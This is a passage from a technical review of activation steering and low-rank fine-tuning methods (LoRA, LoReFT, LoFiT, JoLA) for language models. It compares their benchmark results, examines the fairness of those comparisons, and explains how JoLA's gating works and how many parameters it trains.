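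Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give a general recipe for converting a LoRA update into a steering vector. They multiply the update by a strength s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the adapted one, and measure how fast the activation changes as s rises from zero:

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s × (dh/ds at s = 0)

The derivative depends on the prompt x, so they average it over many prompts to get a fixed vector. This introduces two errors, because the activation may not change linearly with s and the average may differ from the derivative for a particular prompt. They prove that bounds on the second derivatives of h limit both errors.

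To test the recipe, Kunda and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA updates for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They used a classifier to measure how often the models used the requested styles, alone and in combination. Steering vectors at one layer succeeded 42.6% of the time on average, or 46.4% when they also trained the combined update to keep the second derivatives small. The best of five existing steering methods reached 30.3%. Applying the LoRA updates themselves gave 78.2% without the extra training and 79.9% with it.

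A single layer is a severe restriction, so they also added vectors at every layer. With the improved version, the success rates were:

| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | LoRA updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Fixed vectors recovered most of the update's effect on Qwen but only about half on the other two models. The worst case was analogies on Mistral, where the LoRA updates succeeded 76% of the time and fixed vectors at all layers succeeded 0.3% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate the two sources of error, so it is unclear how much an edit that varies with the prompt would recover.

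*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that such variation helps. It treats a prompt's effect as a shift in activations and trains rank-1 edits to copy it, computing a separate strength for each token. These edits outperformed existing steering methods, but prompting still did better on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, because those instructions needed more than one direction.

### The rank of fine-tuning's changes

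Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how many directions full fine-tuning uses. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and activations of length 1,152, separately on four tasks. He then subtracted the original activations from the new ones on held-out examples and split the differences into principal components, perpendicular directions in order of how much of the variation they explain. The leading component explained these shares:

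| Task | Training examples | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 2,000 | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 2,000 | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 89.3% | 20.3% |

At layer 7, a rank-1 edit could reproduce at most 68–79% of the variation on three of the tasks and 89% on the fourth. At layer 22, the limit drops to 17–33%. A linear edit may reproduce less, because it must also predict from h how far to move each token.

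Chopra subtracted the average change before this analysis, so the percentages leave out any constant shift, which a steering vector or an offset could supply. An edit at layer 22 may not need many directions, despite the spread there. Part of that spread comes from changes in earlier layers, which the layers in between have transformed differently for each token. Even a rank-1 edit at layer 7 would produce changes of higher rank by layer 22. The components that explain the most variation also may not be the ones that matter most for the answers.

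### Memorisation tests

Wu and colleagues measured the capacity of an edit directly, by training it to make a model recite text. They used a rank-1 LoReFT edit without the Wh term,

new h = h + Rᵀ(b − Rh)

at one layer and only on the last token of a short, fixed prompt. This edit has 4,097 trainable numbers in LLaMA-7B and 5,121 in LLaMA-13B. After 1,000 passes over the training text, the 7B model could recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without error, with the edit in almost any layer. The 13B model did well up to 2,560 tokens.

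Most of that text probably came from the frozen model, which had very likely seen the book in training. Recall was much worse when Wu and colleagues scrambled the order of the words, and neither model recalled more than 128 random tokens. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a random token carries about 15 bits and 128 of them carry about 1,900 bits. This is roughly 0.5 bits per trainable parameter in the 7B model, well below the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cite for whole networks. Wu and colleagues did not tune the training settings, so the true capacity may be higher.

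They also tested how many separate associations an edit can hold. Each prompt contained a different ID number, and the model had to answer with a random token assigned to that number. One rank-1 edit could store up to 256 pairs, with almost perfect recall at layer 20 of the 13B model. That is about 3,800 bits, or 0.75 bits per trainable parameter. The edit moves every prompt to the same position along R, so the different answers must come from differences between the prompts that the edit preserves and later layers process.

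A small edit can make a model reproduce 2,048 tokens of a famous book but only 128 random tokens. This suggests that the edit can retrieve much that the model already knows but can store little that is new. If so, its capacity should matter most on tasks that require the model to learn many new facts.

### A simple model of data need

Capacity explains why a small edit may fall behind on a large training set. To see why it may lead on a small one, consider a standard approximation from linear regression:

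error = approximation error + σ²p/n

The approximation error is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the method can't express the right answer exactly. The second term is the error from estimating p parameters from n examples with noise variance σ², and it shrinks as n grows.

Take σ² = 1 and compare a small edit, with 10 parameters and an approximation error of 0.05, with a larger one that has 100 parameters and an approximation error of 0.01:

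| Training examples | Small edit | Larger edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 1.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| 2,250 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.011 |

The two edits have equal error when the larger edit's extra estimation error, 90/n, equals its 0.04 advantage in approximation error, which happens at n = 90/0.04 = 2,250 examples. This crossover size would double if the noise variance doubled or if the advantage fell to 0.02. If the small edit could express the task equally well, the larger one would never have lower error.

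These numbers are illustrative and do not predict the crossover for any language model. With real parameter counts, the formula gives implausibly large errors. Rank-1 edits after all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 262,000 trainable numbers, so with 1,000 examples the estimation error would be 262 times the noise variance. Yet edits with thousands of trainable numbers can learn from far fewer examples, as LoReFT did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

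Parameter counts poorly predict how much data a large network needs. Training starts from a model that can already do much of the task, and it usually stops long before it has explored every setting that fits the data. Many combinations of parameters barely affect the output, so errors in them do little harm. A single example can also contain hundreds of answer tokens, each of which provides information. The relevant p is therefore an effective number of parameters, which is usually much smaller than the actual count and depends on the task and the training procedure.

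Experiments with rank support this. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), raising the rank of ReFT from 1 to 8 increased average accuracy over ten tasks from 76.8% to 80.1% in one setting but reduced it from 84.9% to 64.2% in another. LoRA's accuracy also rose and fell without a steady trend. Adila and colleagues found that accuracy on WinoGrande hardly depended on rank in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, higher ranks gave lower and more variable accuracy.

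The general trade-off has better support, though the evidence comes from small artificial networks. A fixed vector fails when different inputs need different shifts. Suppose an attribute has three values, at positions 0, 1 and 3 along a line, and the aim is to move every input to 0. A shift of −1 moves inputs at position 1 to 0, but moves those at position 3 only to 2. A low-rank edit can move each input by the right amount, but training it requires learning more than a single fixed shift.

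*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tested this in 2024 with LoReSt, which adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. In a toy classification task, LoReSt beat fixed vectors when steering required complex changes, as the simple model predicts when a fixed vector has a large approximation error. For easy changes, LoReSt needed more data than fixed vectors did.

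*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) reports similar results from a toy setup that varied task complexity. Fixed vectors got worse as complexity increased, while more expressive methods did so only when data was scarce. With little data, fixed vectors usually performed better even on complex tasks. This is consistent with the formula, because when n is small enough, the estimation error outweighs any difference in approximation error. But unlike language models, the toy networks did not represent features in superposition, and they had to learn categories rather than continuous quantities.

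## Benchmark results with large training sets

The 2024 LoReFT paper by Wu and colleagues contains the standard comparison of low-rank edits with other fine-tuning methods on real language tasks. The comparison covers commonsense questions, arithmetic, instruction following and sentence classification, mostly with at least 10,000 training examples.

### Commonsense and arithmetic

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Adapters*, combined the training sets of eight question-answering tests into Commonsense170K, a collection of about 170,000 questions. The model has to give its answer directly, without showing any reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained on the whole collection for six passes and averaged three random seeds. They compared the results with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns changes to the magnitude and direction of the weights separately. Average accuracy over the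 eight tests, in percent, was:

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.6 |

With LLaMA-7B, LoReFT beat LoRA on all eight tests, by an average of 5.5 points. A third of that lead came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage, where LoReFT scored 93.1% and LoRA scored 78.1%. Without HellaSwag, the average lead is 4.1 points.

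Training on 170,000 examples should have exposed any capacity limit on small edits, but it did not. One reason may be that these tests require little new knowledge. *ZO-Act* (2026) reports that an untrained Llama-3-8B averaged 21.2% on the same eight tests when it had to write out its answers. It scored zero on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would give about 50%, so the zero must come largely from answers in the wrong format. The testing procedure may differ from the one in the 2024 comparison, but training probably helps here partly by teaching the model to answer in the right format, which a small edit can easily do.

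The arithmetic training set, Math10K, also comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues. It has about 10,000 word problems with step-by-step solutions written by ChatGPT, and LoReFT lost to LoRA on it. Wu and colleagues trained for twelve passes, again with three seeds:

| Model | Method | AQuA | GSM8K | MAWPS | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | LoRA | 18.9 | 37.5 | 79.0 | 52.1 | 46.9 |
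| LLaMA-7B | LoReFT | 21.4 | 26.0 | 76.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | LoRA | 18.5 | 47.5 | 83.6 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | LoReFT | 23.6 | 38.1 | 82.4 | 54.2 | 49.6 |

Most of the loss comes from GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that an edit to the prompt has less influence over a long solution. The 13-billion-parameter model did slightly better with LoReFT on the other three tests, averaging 53.4% against 52.2%. That advantage depends on AQuA, which has only 254 test questions. Each question has five options, and all four AQuA scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing.

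### Instruction following and sentence classification

To test instruction following, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 instructions with good answers. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained with LoReFT won 85.6% of the comparisons, averaged over two seeds, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning. LoReFT trained 0.0039% of the parameters, about 1/32 as many as LoRA. With an edit half the size, it still won 84.1%, and with only 1,000 training examples it still won 81.9%.

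The test has 805 instructions, so each score has a standard error (the typical error from using a limited number of instructions) of about 1.3 points. LoReFT's lead over LoRA is probably not due to chance, but the scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning are too close to tell which is better.

GLUE is a group of nine classification and similarity tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Wu and colleagues reported results on eight of them for two RoBERTa models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, using five seeds. On the smaller model, LoReFT averaged 84.2, LoRA 84.7 and full fine-tuning 85.6. On the larger model, they averaged 88.2, 88.1 and 88.6 respectively.

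This near-tie combines losses on the large tasks with gains on small ones. The table gives LoReFT's score minus LoRA's:

| Task | Training examples (approx.) | Smaller RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
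| MRPC | 3,700 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| RTE | 2,500 | +3.7 | +1.2 |

A capacity limit would produce this pattern. The edits had rank 1, and LoRA trained about 16 times as many parameters. On the smaller model, the losses on MNLI and QQP are much larger than the variation between seeds, which is under 0.3 points. The gains on CoLA and RTE are less certain, since scores there vary by roughly three to four points. The tasks differ in kind as well as training set size, so something other than the number of examples could explain the pattern.

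### How fair the 2024 comparison was

Wu and colleagues trained their own methods but took the scores for competing methods from earlier papers. The LoRA scores for arithmetic come from Hu, Wang and colleagues, those for commonsense from the paper that introduced DoRA, and those for UltraFeedback and GLUE from the paper on RED, an earlier activation-editing method. Each of those papers had its own way of choosing settings.

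For LoReFT, Wu and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on 300 held-out GSM8K training questions. They tried seven learning rates and varied the rank, layers and token positions. They used the same settings for the commonsense tasks, changing only the number of passes through the training data. These choices used no test questions. For UltraFeedback, they chose settings by training LLaMA-7B on a different instruction dataset, but scored the results on the same test as the final comparison, with a different GPT-4 model as the judge.

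Wu and colleagues criticise much of the fine-tuning literature for tuning directly on test sets, which inflates scores and makes comparisons unfair. Hu, Wang and colleagues did this when they picked LoRA's rank by its average accuracy on the arithmetic tests. Going from rank 8 to rank 32 raised that average from 60.0% to 61.9%, which favoured the LoRA baseline that LoReFT was later compared with. Wu and colleagues were not fully strict themselves. They chose their instruction-following settings by scores on the final test, and they replaced some random seeds on two GLUE tasks, RTE and CoLA, because results were unstable. On QQP with the larger model, they kept the best of three runs for each seed.

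Math10K also contained questions from three of the arithmetic tests that Hu, Wang and colleagues used, so Wu and colleagues left those three tests out.

LoReFT also trained for longer than LoRA, whose copied scores come from three passes over the data. When Wu and colleagues reran LoReFT with three passes and the same batch size, its commonsense average on LLaMA-7B fell from 80.2% to 79.5%, still well above LoRA's. Its arithmetic average fell from 42.6% to 39.3%, so it trailed LoRA by 7.6 points instead of 4.3.

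A bigger concern is that Hu, Wang and colleagues trained LoRA with a single learning rate, which can make comparisons misleading. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, all ten methods came within 1–2% of one another at their best settings. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA beat LoRA on GSM8K by 11 points at a very low learning rate, but such advantages often disappeared when the comparison covered a wide range of learning rates.

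Neither study tested ReFT. On commonsense tasks, LoReFT beat DoRA by one to two points, and it beat LoRA by about five on three of the four models. If a well-tuned LoRA roughly matches DoRA, LoReFT's advantage over LoRA is probably closer to one or two points than to five. LoReFT might also improve with more tuning, since its settings were chosen on arithmetic tasks.

### Edits at every layer

Adila and colleagues ran a more even comparison in 2026. They trained each method separately on six tasks, used validation data to choose among five learning rates, and averaged five runs, except for full fine-tuning, which they ran once. Their method puts a rank-8 linear edit at the end of every layer.

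The listed training sets have 1,120 examples for ARC-Challenge (science questions), 8,790 for GSM8K, 9,250 for WinoGrande and 9,430 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). ListOps, in which the model evaluates nested list expressions, has 96,000 and AQuA has 97,467. Only ListOps and AQuA are large, meaning they have at least 10,000 examples.

They also tested reduced versions of their own method and two methods that edit the outputs of attention heads, LoFiT and JoLA. The table shows the difference in average accuracy between each method and full fine-tuning, in percentage points. The averages come from the published accuracies because some of the published differences do not match those accuracies.

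| Method | Parameters trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26–0.45% | −2.1 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 0.02–0.04% | −6.6 | −10.9 | −4.7 | −2.7 |
| End-of-layer edit, rank 8 | 0.02–0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 | within 0.9 |
| End-of-layer edit, rank 1 | 0.003–0.005% | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| One fixed vector per layer | 0.001–0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
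| LoFiT | 0.001–0.003% | −6.3 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −8.9 |
| JoLA | 0.003–0.007% | −5.9 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −8.7 |

The rank-8 edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters. They did not consistently beat LoRA, which was 1.7 points ahead on Qwen3-4B. LoRA's deficit on Gemma comes entirely from ListOps, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. On the other five tasks, LoRA averaged 0.4 points above full fine-tuning, and the edits averaged 0.7 points below it.

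ListOps is the most informative of the six for large training sets, because it also has 2,000 test questions, while AQuA has 254. Accuracy on it, in percent, was:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT | End-of-layer edit, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.2 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 65.8 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1 | 78.0 | 68.7 | 74.0 |

With 96,000 training examples, the edits nearly matched full fine-tuning on the two small models. On Qwen3-4B they scored four points below LoRA, which is more than the variation between runs and could indicate limited capacity. There was no such gap on Llama-3.1-8B, where all three methods scored within three points of full fine-tuning.

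LoFiT and JoLA have poor averages on Llama-3.1-8B mostly because of WinoGrande, where they scored 48.7% and 50.3%, no better than guessing. Full fine-tuning scored 86.4% on that task. On the other five tasks, both methods were about three points behind full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 edit was one point behind. WinoGrande is not very useful for comparing methods on Gemma-3-1B, because even full fine-tuning reached only 51.4%.

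ReFT's results look much worse in the 2026 experiment than in the 2024 one. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 64.9% on WinoGrande in 2026, while LoRA scored 84.6%. In 2024, LoReFT beat LoRA on that test with all four models. The 2024 runs trained ReFT for much longer, making six passes over a collection that included about 63,000 WinoGrande questions, or roughly 32,000 training steps. The 2026 runs made one pass over 9,250 questions, or about 1,200 steps.

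Editing positions also differed within the 2026 comparison. Adila and colleagues let ReFT edit either the last prompt token or the first and last seven, but describe no such limit for their own edits. Low-rank linear edits of equal rank can change a single activation in nearly the same ways, so the positions and the training probably matter more than the formula. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for editing every layer without restricting the tokens than against LoReFT's formula.

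The methods scored much closer together on instruction tuning. Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instruction–answer pairs and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for answer length. The win rates were 11.5% for full fine-tuning, 11.0% for their linear edit, 11.0% for ReFT at the same rank in all layers, and 10.5% for LoRA at its better rank. The standard errors were about 0.5 points, so these scores are practically indistinguishable.

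Activation edits can do well at arithmetic. With ordinary training on GSM8K, the end-of-layer edits scored within two points of full fine-tuning on all four models. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, they raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 10.2% to 84.3%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA. Much of that rise may come from learning to finish and format an answer, but LoRA could have gained in the same way and had 13 times as many trainable parameters.

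### Combining weight updates and edits

Adila and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8 points from training weight updates and edits together in perpendicular subspaces. The largest gain is on BoolQ with Llama-3.2-1B, where the combination scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA 84.7%. However, the combination has more parameters than rank-8 LoRA, and rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%.

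Across the nine pairs of model and task, the combination beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied once and lost three times. The largest difference was a five-point loss on WinoGrande with Llama-3.2-1B, where results vary by four to five points between runs. A larger LoRA therefore seems to provide most of the combination's benefit.

Hill (2025), in *HEFT*, trained the two in sequence. He first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on BoolQ's 9,427 training examples and merged the update into the weights. He then froze the model and trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit in one layer. Accuracy on 3,270 validation questions was:

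| Training | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT alone, 20 passes | 83.36% | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA alone, 20 passes | 85.05% | 6 h 52 min |
| LoRA then ReFT, 3 passes each | 85.17% | 1 h 23 min |
| LoRA then ReFT, 20 passes each | 85.47% | 9 h 11 min |

Hill interprets this as strong synergy, but the short combination beat LoRA alone by only 0.12 points, or about four questions. The long combination beat it by 14 questions, which is within the sampling error. Hill reports no repeated runs and no result for LoRA alone after three passes. LoRA alone may have reached 85% by then, in which case the time saved would come from stopping early and the edit would have added little.

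Hill's single ReFT edit, with 32,772 trainable parameters, came within 1.7 points of LoRA on more than 9,000 examples. It might have come closer with a different learning rate, because Hill used 0.0002 for both methods, while the best rate for LoReFT in the 2024 search was 0.0009.

### Why one training set size is not enough

A benchmark with a fixed training set gives only one point on each method's learning curve, so it can't show whether the methods would rank differently with a larger or smaller training set, as they do in the simple regression model above.

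Comparing tasks with training sets of different sizes does not isolate the effect of size, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much the model already knows. LoReFT beat LoRA with every model on the two ARC science tests, which supply only about 3,400 of the questions in Commonsense170K. But the model also learned to answer multiple-choice questions from the other 167,000, so it was not learning from a small dataset.

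In their survey, Ostermann and colleagues rate ReFT highly for reliability based on the 2024 benchmarks, but they found no evidence that it learns better from a few examples than other parameter-efficient methods. Testing that requires training the same methods on the same task with several training set sizes.

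## Choosing which heads and dimensions to edit

A small training set has too few examples to assess each place where a model could be edited. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers, for a total of 1,024 heads and 131,072 dimensions. Several methods therefore edit only some heads or dimensions, which they have to choose using the same few examples.

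### Selecting heads in a separate training run

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, train twice. The first run finds the heads and the second learns the edit:

1. Every head gets a scaling vector A of 128 numbers, which starts close to zero, and the edit replaces the head's output z with (1 + A) ⊙ z. Training adjusts A on the task's examples, with a penalty on the size of its entries. Each head's score is the length of its A, and the K heads with the highest scores go on to the second run.
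2. The second run discards the scaling vectors and trains an offset v for each chosen head: new z = z + v.

Editing 3% of the heads in Llama-2 7B gives K = 32, so the final edit has 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, as many as a single steering vector in the residual stream. But the first run trains 131,072 numbers.

To find out whether the choice of heads matters, Yin and colleagues kept the second run and changed the way of choosing. They used three tasks with 134 to 326 training examples: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MQuAKE (reasoning from a made-up fact in the prompt) and CLUTRR (working out family relationships). Averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B, accuracy in percent was:

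| Heads with trained offsets | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random heads | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Whole layers that best separate right from wrong answers | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |
| Heads with the largest offsets in a first run | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Heads that best separate right from wrong answers | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
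| Heads with the largest scaling vectors (LoFiT) | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Averaged across tasks, LoFiT gained 35 points over the unedited model. Offsets on random heads gained 31, so choosing the heads added about four. Choosing them added six points on TruthfulQA and five on MQuAKE, but almost none on CLUTRR.

Training the offsets mattered much more than choosing the heads. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method, selects heads by how well a small classifier can tell right answers from wrong ones using the head's output. It then adds the difference between the mean activations for truthful and untruthful answers. On Llama-2 7B, ITI averaged 45.4% over the three tasks. When Yin and colleagues trained offsets on heads selected the same way, the average was 72.5%.

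The best heads also depend on the task. On TruthfulQA, offsets on heads selected for another task scored up to ten points lower than offsets on heads selected for TruthfulQA, and in the 13-billion-parameter model they could do worse than offsets on random heads. Heads selected for the task were also necessary on MQuAKE, but on CLUTRR any set worked about equally well. The sets for different tasks overlapped only slightly, and each was concentrated in a few neighbouring layers.

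### Learning the selection and the edit together

LoFiT has two awkward features. The user must set the number of heads in advance, and the first run measures how useful it is to rescale a head, although the final edit shifts it instead. In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) propose JoLA, which learns the selection and the edit in one run. It edits each head's output with

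new z = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

Here m is a scaling vector, a is an offset, and g_m and g_a are gates between 0 and 1. Suppose a head had only two dimensions, with z = (2, −1), m = (0.5, 0) and a = (0, 1). The gates then allow four kinds of edit:

| g_m | g_a | New z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, −1), unchanged |
| 1 | 0 | (3, −1) |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 0) |

After training, each of JoLA's gates is a fixed number, whereas the gates in some steering methods depend on the prompt. JoLA's gates select heads for a task, and the same edit applies to every input.

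### How a gate learns to close

Ideally each gate would be exactly 0 or 1, and training would add a fixed penalty for each open gate. Gradient descent can't minimize this penalty directly, because the number of open gates changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Two gates on each of 1,024 heads also give 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations, far too many to try.

JoLA borrows its solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, who wanted to remove unneeded weights from a network. They make each gate random during training and learn a number θ that controls how likely it is to be open. (They write log α for θ.) The resulting gate has what they call a hard concrete distribution, and each training step draws a value as follows:

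1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1 and compute L = log(u/(1 − u)), which is equally likely to be positive or negative.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((L + θ)/β), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This gives a number between 0 and 1, and a low temperature β makes values near the two ends more common.
3. Stretch the range so that it extends a little below 0 and a little above 1. With limits of −0.1 and 1.1, the stretched value is 1.2s − 0.1.
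4. Replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The result is the gate g.

The last two steps allow the gate g to be exactly 0 or 1 while leaving some values in between, where a small change in θ changes g. For example, with θ = 0 and β = 0.33, a draw of u = 0.4 gives L = −0.41, s = 0.23 and g = 0.17. A draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.015, which makes the stretched value negative, so g = 0.

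The chance that a gate is open has a simple formula. The gate is above zero when 1.2s − 0.1 > 0, which means s > 1/12. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into

(L + θ)/β > log(1/11) = −2.398

With β = 0.33, this becomes L > −θ − 0.791. Since the chance that L exceeds any number c is sigmoid(−c),

P(open) = sigmoid(θ + 0.791)

| θ | Chance of being open during training | Gate value with the noise removed |
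|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 69% | 0.50 |
| −3 | 10% | 0 |

Lai and colleagues specify a temperature of 0.33 but not the limits. Limits of −0.1 and 1.1 are a reasonable guess for JoLA, because Louizos and colleagues use them in their example and public code by the programmer justheuristic combines them with a temperature of 0.33. Other limits would change the percentages somewhat.

JoLA adds these probabilities to the training loss:

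loss = task loss + λ Σ P(open)

The sum over all the gates is the expected number of open ones. If θ were 2 for all 2,048 gates, about 1,930 would be open on average; if θ were −3, about 200 would. Keeping a gate open is worthwhile only if its edit lowers the task loss by more than the penalty λ. The penalty depends on the probability that the gate is open, not on the size of m or a, so it doesn't shrink useful edits. The more common L1 penalty depends on absolute size and shrinks useful edits along with useless ones.

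After training, Lai and colleagues fix each gate at its expected value and drop the edits whose gates are close to zero. In a run on a science question-answering dataset, all gates started open and most closed during training. The scaling gates closed more often than the offset gates. This is consistent with a separate test, where offsets contributed more than scaling.

### Tests of JoLA's gates

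Lai and colleagues tested JoLA with and without its gates on six tasks, using 200 training examples for each, and it performed clearly better with the gates. The researchers suggest that some heads can be edited safely while edits to others disrupt the model, and that an ungated method can't separate the two. But removing the gates also makes JoLA edit every head at full strength, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing good heads and how much from making fewer or weaker edits.

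Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *JoLA*, a set of conference slides, give scores for two further comparisons. One replaces the two gates on each head with a single shared gate. The other replaces the gates with one of three existing ways of selecting heads, SMP, DSP and PASS, all of which come from work on pruning heads. The table shows the best of the three for each task, with accuracy for the first four tasks and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, for the last two:

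| Task | Qwen-2.5: best rival | Qwen-2.5: shared gate | Qwen-2.5: separate gates | Llama-3.1: best rival | Llama-3.1: shared gate | Llama-3.1: separate gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 56.8 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 51.1 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| WinoGrande | 51.8 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 58.3 |
| Law | 21.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Physics | 37.0 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
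| E2E (restaurant descriptions) | 9.8 | 26.5 | 28.3 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| WebNLG (text from data) | 21.4 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 15.3 | 23.0 | 24.4 |

Separate gates outperformed a shared gate in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. The individual differences are small, but their consistency makes a real advantage likely. The advantage would make sense if some heads need only a shift and others only rescaling.

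The rival selectors made the model so much worse than no editing that poor head selection can't be the only problem, so the comparison is weak evidence about how to select heads. On SIQA with Qwen, the best of them scored 56.8%, while the unedited model scored 76.6%. On physics with Llama, the best rival scored 13.3% and the unedited model 24%. Lai and colleagues blame the small training set, pointing out that SMP needs a lot of data to train its pruner and that noisy gradients make DSP's selections unreliable. Poor settings could have had the same effect.

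JoLA itself scored 75.8% on SIQA, slightly below the unedited Qwen model. JoLA can leave a model unchanged by closing all its gates, but it decides which gates to close based on the loss on its 200 training examples. Edits that lower this loss can still reduce accuracy on new questions.

Editing more places can also hurt performance when the edits are gated. In the slides, gated edits to both heads and MLP outputs did worse than gated edits to just one of the two. The gates evidently didn't turn off every harmful edit.

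JoLA also beat LoFiT in these experiments, by 14 points on average over eight commonsense tasks with Llama. This is weak evidence for JoLA's way of selecting heads, because Lai and colleagues averaged LoFiT's scores over five combinations of settings, some of which may have suited it badly. Adila and colleagues compared the two methods in 2026 with larger training sets and tuned learning rates, and JoLA and LoFiT each had the higher average on two of the four models.

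### JoLA's parameter count

JoLA's published size needs a correction. The paper lists both JoLA and LoFiT at 0.0002% of Llama-3 8B's parameters, but elsewhere gives 0.002% for LoFiT, and the slides give 0.0035%. A direct count for JoLA is straightforward:

- Scaling vectors and offsets: 2 × 1,024 heads × 128 = 262,144
- Gates: 2 × 1,024 = 2,048
- Total: 264,192, or about 0.0033% of 8 billion

LoFiT's first run trains 131,072 parameters, or 0.0016% of the model. Its final edit has between 4,096 and 16,384 parameters for the 32 to 128 heads that Lai and colleagues tried, which is at most 0.0002%. The smallest published figure therefore fits LoFiT's final edit. It would fit JoLA only after training, and only if about 125 of the 2,048 vectors were still in use, because JoLA has about 16 times as many parameters during training.

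### Selecting single dimensions

A head is itself a bundle of 128 dimensions, and some of them may help with a task while others hurt. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that this is the usual case. When a weight matrix W multiplies an activation x, the result is a sum with one term per dimension:

Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d

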